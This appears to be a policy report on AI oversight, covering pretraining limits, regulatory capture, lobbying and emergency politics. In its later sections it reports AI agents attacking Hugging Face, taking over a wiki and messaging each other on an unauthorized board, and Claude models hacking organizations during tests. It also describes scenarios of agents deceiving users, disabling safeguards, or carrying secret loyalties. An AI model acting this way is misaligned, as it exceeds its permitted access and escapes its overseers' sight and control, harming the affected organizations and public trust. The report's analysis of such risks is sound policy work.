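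Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against human intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also raised the problem that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

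#### How much a limit would slow AI

The best available estimate of the effect comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), which compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a general index of ability rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the result also held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if companies put all their effort into methods the limit still allows.

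If danger rose in step with the index, halving the speed would make danger double about every twelve months instead of every six. With oversight 18 months behind, the gap would eventually fall from a factor of 8 to about 3. But the AI Office's staff would still take twice as long as danger to double, so a limit of this kind would narrow the gap without letting oversight overtake danger.

Part of the gain could also be temporary. Larsen and colleagues warn of an overhang, a stock of discoveries that companies have made but not yet used. If algorithms became six times as efficient during a one-year pause in pretraining, a company could start its next training run with a sixfold advantage as soon as the limit rose. Someone who had not agreed to any limit could also steal the discoveries. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning on today's pretrained models might be enough to produce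 a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably find ways around the limit.

They support the proposal anyway, though they would much prefer an agreement that also restricted research on better algorithms. A delay gives people extra time now, and it does harm overall only if the later catching up is bad enough to outweigh that benefit. Companies could raise the limit gradually to avoid a sudden jump, and a first agreement, even one with gaps, could be amended. This reasoning seems right but incomplete, because an amendment would need the consent of companies that had by then learned to profit from the gaps.

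#### What companies would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to that of its own risk assessors, so that the evaluators can check such figures.

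These measures are closer to the dangers that could arise inside a laboratory, but they are harder to verify. A third party can calculate a model's loss on an agreed set of texts with little judgment. To decide how much of a research project AI performed, an evaluator has to know how the work was done and judge which parts mattered. Governments would therefore still need to build expertise under a limit on development. If only the companies can check the measurements, the agreement depends on their willingness to report that they have reached a limit.

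Anthropic has also begun to slow down slightly. Landymore reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a speed limit on AI development on November 30, the same day as Altman and Brockman's post. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

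A two-week wait is long enough for a company's own staff to run another round of tests, but it is short for a government. CAISSI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release. If CAISSI received a new Claude model on the first day of the wait and also took 22 days, its findings would come out eight days after Anthropic could have started using the model to build its successor.

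## Whether regulators come to serve the companies they oversee

A government could keep pace with AI and still protect people badly if its officials came to put the companies' interests first. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence shifts regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. It threatens the second premise, that oversight grows stronger, because a captured agency can gain staff, money and legal powers every year while doing less for the public.

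### How capture works

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries seek regulation because governments can give them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products and fix prices. In return, politicians get votes and campaign money.

An industry tends to win contests over regulation because each company has far more at stake than each citizen. Suppose a weak safety rule saves five AI companies $1 billion a year and costs 340 million Americans $2 billion. The average company gains $200 million a year, while the average American loses about $6. The companies will pay lawyers to read every draft of the rule, but almost no citizens will spend an evening studying it to save $6.

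Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads had less business to lose to trucking, which competed with them mainly over short distances.

Officials also depend on companies for information, because the people who best know how a technology works and what a rule would cost usually work in the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) explains that large companies often recommend standards that match what they already do, which smaller competitors struggle to meet. Officials may also hesitate to offend an industry they hope to join later.

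Regulators who come to serve the companies they oversee may narrow a definition, extend a grace period, or have inspectors give warnings instead of fines. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this doesn't have to involve corruption. Officials who hear mostly from companies can sincerely come to agree with them.

Stigler was thinking mainly of rules that protect established companies from competition. For dangerous AI, rules that are too weak are the greater concern. A rule that kept new developers out might raise prices, but it would also leave the government fewer developers to watch.

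### Bernstein's life cycle

The political scientist Marver Bernstein thought regulators decline with age. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he described four stages in the life of an American regulatory commission. The first is a campaign for a law, which can take 20 years or more. In the second, the young commission is vigorous but inexperienced, and companies fight it in court. In the third, the public and legislators lose interest, and the commission learns to avoid conflict with the companies it deals with every day. In the fourth, old age, it mainly protects the industry.

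In Bernstein's account, commissions gain experience over time but lose the will to use it against the industry, which is nearly the opposite of the second premise.

Airline regulation fits his account well. Congress began to regulate fares and routes in 1938, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which soon took over the job, admitted no new airlines to the main routes in the next forty years. Congress then deregulated the industry and closed the board in 1985. So legislators can end even deep capture, but here it took them decades.

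Bernstein's account, in which regulators decline because the public loses interest, does not fit every agency. The FDA gained staff and powers for a century, while critics thought the Atomic Energy Commission was too lenient from its early years. A regulator's independence therefore does not depend on its age alone. Drug disasters repeatedly renewed public interest in the FDA, and AI incidents could do the same for a testing body if they were frequent and visible enough.

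### Telling capture from honest agreement

A regulator that agrees with a company may simply be right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out three things that anyone alleging capture should show:

1. A defensible account of what the public interest requires.
2. A shift in policy away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

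They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still helps but less than it should. Dickinson's main example looks like weak capture. In 2018 a property developer threatened to put a strict privacy law to California's voters, so legislators rushed to pass their own version, which included some language from lobbyists. The law had vague definitions and exceptions that suited industry, but Dickinson accepts that it meaningfully expanded people's rights. That gain doesn't fit his conclusion that the real choice is between the status quo and whatever Google might want the law to be.

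#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of its safety work. Under a system it adopted in 2005, Boeing employees check Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

The 737 MAX had new software that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A House committee reported in 2020 that on other safety questions, FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. It also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 percent of respondents who did work on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure.

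The case easily meets the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test, since the public interest requires that an airliner not crash because of one faulty sensor. The decisions of FAA managers and the agency's growing reliance on Boeing are evidence of a shift. Boeing also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law that took effect 24 days before the first crash. That law cannot have caused the failure, because the FAA had approved the plane in 2017.

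Two other explanations account for part of what happened. First, the FAA had too few engineers to check everything itself, and delegation seemed to work, because US passenger airlines went nine years without a fatal accident before April 2018. Second, Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. That deception does not necessarily mean the FAA was captured, though an agency is easier to deceive if it has handed most of the checking to the company.

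Weak capture combined with deception probably best describes the FAA's oversight of Boeing. People were still far safer with the agency than without it, and in December 2020 Congress gave it more control over the Boeing employees who act on the FAA's behalf.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes Anthropic's June 2026 proposals as an FAA-style testing regime. A testing body as understaffed as the AI Office would be tempted to let developers' employees do the evaluations, much as the FAA did. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government employees inside the companies. They would at least not work for the developers, though they could still grow close to the people they worked beside.

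### What people in AI policy saw in 2024

Some of the best early evidence about AI comes from interviews. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

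| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials, directly or through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund university research and supply computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their systems or release flattering ones | 9 |
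| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for articles and co-host events with news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to candidates | 4 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about their influence. The majority feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none at all. Only three discussed the older worry that companies would use rules to shut out competitors. One of them thought this worry did not apply to AI, because a single training run can cost a billion dollars, which already keeps most competitors out.

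Agenda-setting is hard to detect because it happens before anyone drafts a rule. For example, a company can announce its own safety policy, and officials may then treat it as the natural starting point for a law. Interviewees also described companies warning that regulation would help China win an AI race. Such a warning may be sincere or even right, so Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence about the result as well as the lobbying.

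The study's sample was small and not random, and the counts show how many people mentioned a channel, not how well it worked. Its interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. If experts disagree this much about what regulation is for, people will often disagree about whether a given policy results from regulatory capture.

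### Money and jobs in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have greatly increased their lobbying since those interviews. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Older companies still spend more, including Meta, which spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

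Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million of lobbying from January to March by 11 technology companies and their trade associations. At that rate they would spend $80 million in a year, eight times CAISSI's regular budget, though much of this lobbying concerns social media and other matters besides AI. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that AI companies' lobbying spiked in the third quarter, when stricter regulation was becoming more likely. Stigler would have expected this, because companies have more to gain from influence when officials are about to make decisions.

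#### Elections

The industry spent much more on elections. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the spending came from two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

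*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $21.3 million on one candidate in a New York primary, Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act. That sum is about twice CAISSI's regular annual budget. Leading the Future opposed Bores and Public First supported him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

The general election went badly for the industry. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by either network lost, and that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and observers told him the industry had noticed how unpopular AI was.

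These results are evidence against a simple version of Stigler's theory, which assumes that the public pays little attention. But voters were reacting to data centers and lost jobs, and few of them will follow an argument about who should license AI evaluators. Election spending can also influence officials even when it doesn't win elections. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that when Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates, many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who saw what Bores faced might decide not to sponsor a similar bill.

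The two networks want different laws, so the industry is not a single interest group. The economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, as summarized by the R Street Institute, explains how companies and campaigners can support the same rules. Baptists supported for moral reasons the bans on selling alcohol that bootleggers supported because they were good for business. A company that wants stricter AI rules may share the motives of safety campaigners, hope to burden its competitors, or both.

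#### Staff

People have moved in both directions between AI companies and government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that year. The committee that vets such jobs told him not to lobby the government on the companies' behalf. Sriram Krishnan moved from Andreessen Horowitz to the White House, where he advised on AI policy.

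None of these moves is evidence that anyone weakened a rule. A government that refused to hire from industry would also have fewer good testers. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected the problem to grow once AI laws took effect, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote those laws.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety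 bill after a safety backlash*).

Four months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had published a policy framework that was stronger in several ways:

| Question | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an evaluator is qualified? | Government sets standards and explores licensing | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Who pays evaluators? | Government or a common industry fund | The developer may, if payment does not depend on the result |
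| How can government stop a dangerous model? | Several options, from agency orders to lawsuits | Only through a federal court |
| When does federal law override state law? | Only if it is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | It overrides some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The bill angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but the bill does not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress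 could strengthen the rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim also found some parts of the bill better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's section on state laws, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called "not precise enough". He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports.

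Anthropic also had reason to fear arbitrary use of government power. In June the Trump administration had effectively restricted the company's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A federal court had found another government action against Anthropic to be unconstitutional retaliation. These events could justify requiring a court's approval to block a model, but they do not explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

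By Carpenter and Moss's test, this was an attempt to influence the law rather than capture, because a company wrote rules for itself and took them to legislators but no policy had changed as a result. People also disagree about what the public interest requires. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it. A year later, critics accused the company of wanting too little regulation.

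AI companies have also asked for stronger testing bodies. In its June framework, Anthropic wrote that a government agency should ideally be able to evaluate models and assess risks itself, and could eventually replace private evaluators. A good testing body helps a company by finding flaws and reassuring customers, so a request for one is weak evidence about the company's motives. The body's power to act on its findings matters more. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic's proposal, unlike OpenAI's, would let government block or reverse a release.

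### When capture is most likely

Bernstein expected capture to come late, but a new AI regulator may depend most on companies in its first years. Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, warns that regulators with too little expertise are open to "informational capture", in which companies decide what officials know. A testing body with 36 people has to accept far more of what companies tell it than one with 360.

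The timing of capture makes a large difference to the second premise. Suppose an agency's capacity triples over ten years, and only the share it uses independently of industry counts as useful oversight. If that share falls from 80 percent to 40 percent, as Bernstein would expect, useful oversight grows only 1.5-fold. If the share rises from 40 percent to 80 percent as officials gain expertise, useful oversight grows sixfold. Capture that starts early and then fades would therefore support the claim that oversight starts weak and improves.

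Companies' influence over regulators might not fade. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that AI regulators would repeat earlier failures to enforce rules on technology companies. One recalled that regulators had failed to enforce some rules online for up to ten years, such as those against racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook, because they did not understand what was happening. Companies built their systems around this lack of enforcement, which made the old protections harder to restore. An early AI law that companies helped to weaken could last even longer. Congress took 14 to 32 years to replace weak laws on steamboats, drugs and nuclear power.

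Different kinds of influence probably peak at different times. Regulators should depend less on companies for information if testing bodies gain expertise and legal access to models. Pressure from lobbying and job offers should rise as regulators gain power, because companies have more to gain from influencing them. Public attention, which makes capture harder, rises after incidents and then fades. An AI regulator could therefore know too little at first, do fairly well for a while, and later lose too much of its independence.

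### More authority, more to capture

Some scholars conclude that governments should be slow to create powerful AI regulators. Companies have little reason to influence an agency that only publishes test results, but winning over one that can stop a release is valuable. If a model earns its developer $500 million a month, avoiding a one-month delay is worth about 140 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

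Besides AI companies, groups whose income AI threatens might try to influence a central regulator for their own benefit, by pressing it to restrict useful AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies among these groups. A regulator can also come to serve the politicians above it, which is one of the fears about CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House.

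The risk of capture is a good reason to limit what a regulator may decide, but a weak reason to have no regulator. Without one, a developer decides alone whether its model is safe to release, and has just as large a financial interest in the answer. Private evaluators can be captured too, as Wei and colleagues point out, especially if the companies they assess choose and pay them.

AI companies could pay evaluators through a common fund, so that an evaluator's income would not depend on its findings. If five companies each paid in $10 million a year, evaluators would have $50 million, five times CAISI's regular budget. Anthropic's framework also suggests assigning evaluators at random. If one evaluator in five is lenient, a company that can choose will pick that one every time, but random assignment would give the company the lenient one only a fifth of the time.

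Governments could also restrict companies' contacts with officials and make those contacts more visible. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* calls for binding rules on these contacts, based on experience with the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that disclosure would be enough. The researchers put more weight on expertise inside government and on independent funding for universities and outside groups, because officials who can check a company's claims depend less on that company.

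Some safeguards make it harder to recruit staff. Governments can make officials wait a year or two after leaving before they join a company they regulated. If a specialist could earn $300,000 a year more in industry, a two-year wait would cost that person $600,000, and many would not apply. A government that wants testers who are both independent and expert therefore has to pay them considerably more, or make a long career in public service attractive enough that they don't want to leave.

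## How emergencies change oversight

Emergency politics, in which a government facing a declared or perceived crisis makes decisions faster and with fewer checks, can make oversight better or worse. Testing bodies normally get their money and powers through slow bargaining, but in an emergency a government can supply both within weeks. Some people therefore expect oversight to improve quickly once enough voters fear AI. But officials in a hurry also skip the hearings, second opinions and court reviews that catch mistakes.

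### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

Britain announced its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, a few weeks into the country's first COVID-19 lockdown. Its chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reported directly to the prime minister, and her team combined people from the drug industry, the civil service and the armed forces.

Britain's vaccine task force bought vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. By December it had agreements with seven developers using four different methods. If each vaccine had an independent 30 percent chance of success, ordering seven instead of one would have raised the chance of getting at least one that worked from 30 to 92 percent. In normal times, few finance ministries would approve a plan if most of the purchases might fail. Britain gave its first dose on December 8, less than eight months after it announced the task force.

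During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government kept the most important check on new vaccines. Its medicines regulator still examined trials involving tens of thousands of people, and saved time by reviewing the data as they arrived. The regulator could do this because it already had trained staff and decades of experience. An AI testing body would have much less to draw on in an emergency.

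In the same months, the government bought masks and gowns with far weaker checks. Officials set up a "high-priority lane" for suppliers that politicians and senior officials had recommended. The National Audit Office found that about one in ten suppliers in that lane won contracts (47 of 493), compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the rest. The High Court later ruled the lane unlawful.

In 2023, British ministers set up a task force on frontier AI, modeled on the Vaccine Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. It later became AISI. Ministers acted before any AI disaster, which shows that a government can copy emergency methods without waiting for an emergency. But capacity built this way may not last. By the end of 2022, Britain had folded the Vaccine Taskforce into other bodies and sold a vaccine manufacturing center built partly with public money.

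### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow in a crisis and shrink afterward, but stay larger than they would have been without it, a pattern he called a ratchet. Agencies and beneficiaries defend the new programs, and the public gets used to a larger government.

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce during the First World War. In March 1933, in peacetime, President Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the United States. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks and set some of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing them, and one of the most disputed lapsed only in 2020.

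The theory is hard to test because nobody knows how large a government would have become without the crisis. Some emergency powers do disappear. The United States ended most of its rationing and price controls within about two years of the Second World War.

A ratchet could strengthen AI oversight in the way the second premise requires, for example if legislators responded to an accident by giving inspectors the right to enter AI laboratories and never took it away. But expertise is harder to keep than legal powers, because an agency needs new funding every year to keep its specialists, while a power stays in force until it expires or someone repeals it.

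Suppose a government responds to an accident by giving itself the power to shut down data centers and expanding its testing staff from 100 to 400. Five years later, with no further accidents, it still has the power, but budget cuts have reduced the staff to 150. It is better at stopping AI development than it was before the accident, but only slightly better at judging when to stop it.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

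In *Autocratization by Decree*, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to lose some of its democratic features, such as fair elections or independent courts, while a state of emergency was in force.

This is a relative increase. If the usual chance of decline were 4 percent a year, for example, it would be 7 percent under an emergency, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

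The study also can't show how much of the difference emergencies caused. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or uprising can lead to both the declaration and the decline. Statistical controls help only as far as researchers can measure these dangers and intentions. Still, the result fits the fact that emergency powers let leaders bypass the institutions that normally restrain them.

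For AI, the finding suggests that a government could get better at controlling companies while courts, legislators and journalists got worse at controlling the government. The oversight gap as defined in this report would shrink, but citizens might be no safer.

### Leicht's dangerous interval

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht argues that the worst time for policy will come between the widespread use of human-level AI and the development of superintelligence. He expects this interval to last years, because companies will need time to deploy the technology, build more computing power and find new methods. He accepts that his argument does not apply if human-level AI leads to superintelligence almost at once.

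Leicht thinks politicians will pay far more attention to AI in these years than they do now, and will consider drastic measures. Some may be sensible, but others could be disastrous, such as a hasty nationalization that leaves a few people in control of superintelligence. He expects three disruptions to make bad choices more likely.

Job loss is one emergency that could change oversight. AI agents that could replace office workers would hurt young, wealthy and politically active people in every region at about the same time. Angry voters might then demand crackdowns on AI or call for welfare programs that the government couldn't afford for long. Such measures could easily miss the most dangerous systems. A ban on AI in accounting firms, for example, would protect accountants without changing what a developer runs inside its own data center.

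Another possible emergency is conflict between countries. Countries without access to the best AI could lose whole industries, especially if they sell digital services abroad. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive military advantage might attack first. Leicht cites Japan's war with Russia in 1904 and Germany's decisions in 1914 as cases where fear of a rival's progress led to escalation.

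Finally, institutions may fail to keep up. Leicht expects so many alarms on so many subjects that officials will struggle to tell which ones matter. Even the "wake-up call" that people often hope will make legislators take AI seriously might come too late for a government to build the capacity to act on it.

Skipping review makes errors much more likely when officials have many decisions to make. Suppose a government makes 20 major decisions about AI in a year, and one draft decision in ten contains a serious mistake. If ordinary review catches three quarters of these mistakes, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one gets through. Without review, the chance is 88 percent.

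Leicht relies on historical comparisons, but some historical cases are evidence against his view. Congress passed its drug laws of 1938 and 1962 soon after disasters, and both improved on earlier law, partly because specialists had proposals ready. Leicht doubts that specialists can prepare in the same way for superintelligence. He thinks people know too little about it to write useful policies now, and that most detailed proposals will miss the point.

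That advice is risky if superintelligence comes soon after human-level AI. The SAFE AI Act's main provisions would start 18 months after enactment, and the EU took more than five years from proposing its AI Act to enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. A government that waited for human-level AI before drafting its rules might not finish them before superintelligence arrived.

### Hobbhahn's powder keg

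*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn, describes what could go wrong in the same interval. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. He calls this his median scenario for how a catastrophe would happen, but he doesn't consider it the most likely outcome overall.

In the scenario, developers can control transformative AI well enough to get valuable work from it, but do not know how to control superintelligence reliably. Going from transformative AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. At least three companies are within six months of each other, so none feels able to stop. War, an engineered pandemic, a seizure of power by a company or country, and AI that escapes control all become serious possibilities at about the same time.

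Almost everyone in the scenario knows the situation is dangerous. Each company and government responds sensibly to its incentives and the little time it has, and blames someone else for the race. Governments have set up AI testing institutes but never given them much money or a strong mandate. No president has a last-resort plan for breaking the deadlock.

Accidents also become routine. AI agents regularly deceive their users or try to turn off safeguards, and some failures kill people. The systems are so useful that no single failure seems bad enough to justify stopping, so a society can have many warnings and never treat the situation as an emergency.

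The first part of the scenario has held up fairly well. By December 2026, Congress had passed no major law on frontier AI safety, and the federal testing body still had a budget of $10 million. But Hobbhahn thought it extremely unlikely that any company would voluntarily pause, and OpenAI paused briefly in September 2026 and Anthropic briefly delayed a training run. This suggests that companies have somewhat more freedom to slow down than he expected.

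Leicht and Hobbhahn both accept that attention to AI will rise, but neither thinks that judgment will necessarily improve as a result. The timing argument depends on that improvement. A legislature that debates AI every day can still, for example, pass a law that covers the wrong systems.

### Checks that depend on people

Emergency powers are less dangerous when a leader needs many people to carry out orders. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. A special forces commander later testified that he had not followed an order to drag the lawmakers out.

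Leaders have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check on leaders' power. If AI systems could do the work of these people, a leader would need far fewer willing people.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 3 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 5 percent. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, the chance of keeping it secret would rise to 74 percent.

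Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier:

- A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey one person rather than the law.
- Someone at a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden while the army and civil service adopted it.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

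An emergency makes each of these easier. A president could tell an agency to replace its lawyers with AI because a crisis leaves no time for their objections. Wartime secrecy could also keep the best models in the hands of a few officials, with no outsiders to test the models for hidden loyalties.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends the argument to whole populations. Rulers and wealthy people have had reasons to provide schools and accept elections because they depended on ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI and robots supplied production and military strength, those reasons would weaken. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but extreme outcome. He also expects governments competing with other countries to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, which would concentrate economic power further.

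Much of this depends on machines that don't yet exist. A president can't yet replace an army with robots, and agencies have been slow to adopt even ordinary AI tools. AI could also strengthen checks if developers trained it to refuse illegal orders and outsiders could verify that it would. Losing human checks would still be very hard to reverse, because the people who might object would no longer be able to block an order by refusing to carry it out.

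### The Hugging Face intrusion

The events of July 2026 are only a partial test of how governments respond to an AI emergency. Nobody died and the harm was limited, so governments faced much less pressure than they would after a disaster.

When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, people believed that one or two agents had carried it out. Five weeks later, METR published an investigation that found about 700 agents had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorized. Anyone who made decisions in the first month was badly mistaken about what had happened.

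On July 30, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organizations during cybersecurity tests.

#### How European officials found out

The lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a blog post, but Commission officials told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before going public (Foo Yun Chee, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both accounts could be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament. In either case, officials found out because the companies told them.

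Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the AI Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not cover similar ones in future. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, one reason is that the act's duties for the riskiest models begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said it had never released the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The law is therefore least certain to apply to models still inside the laboratory, where a dangerous one would appear first.

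Other incidents showed the same dependence on outsiders or on the company. Independent researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI later filed a report. The AI Office knew of another incident, involving the software repository RubyGems, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not fully specify how serious an incident has to be.

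#### What Europe did

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, a date legislators had set two years earlier, though the timing made them look like a response to the attack.

Reports of new staff were also misleading. On July 30, Soares explained that the Commission had only proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The next day, Sam McNeil (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people. The existing AI safety team also had 38 members.

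Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units and reports that the Commission expected about 40 more posts to open during 2027. That would be an increase of more than half, but the new officials would arrive five to seventeen months after the attack. The European Parliament gave final approval to the 2027 budget in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026), so recruitment may begin soon.

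The Commission did use its existing authority. By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's incidents. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes.

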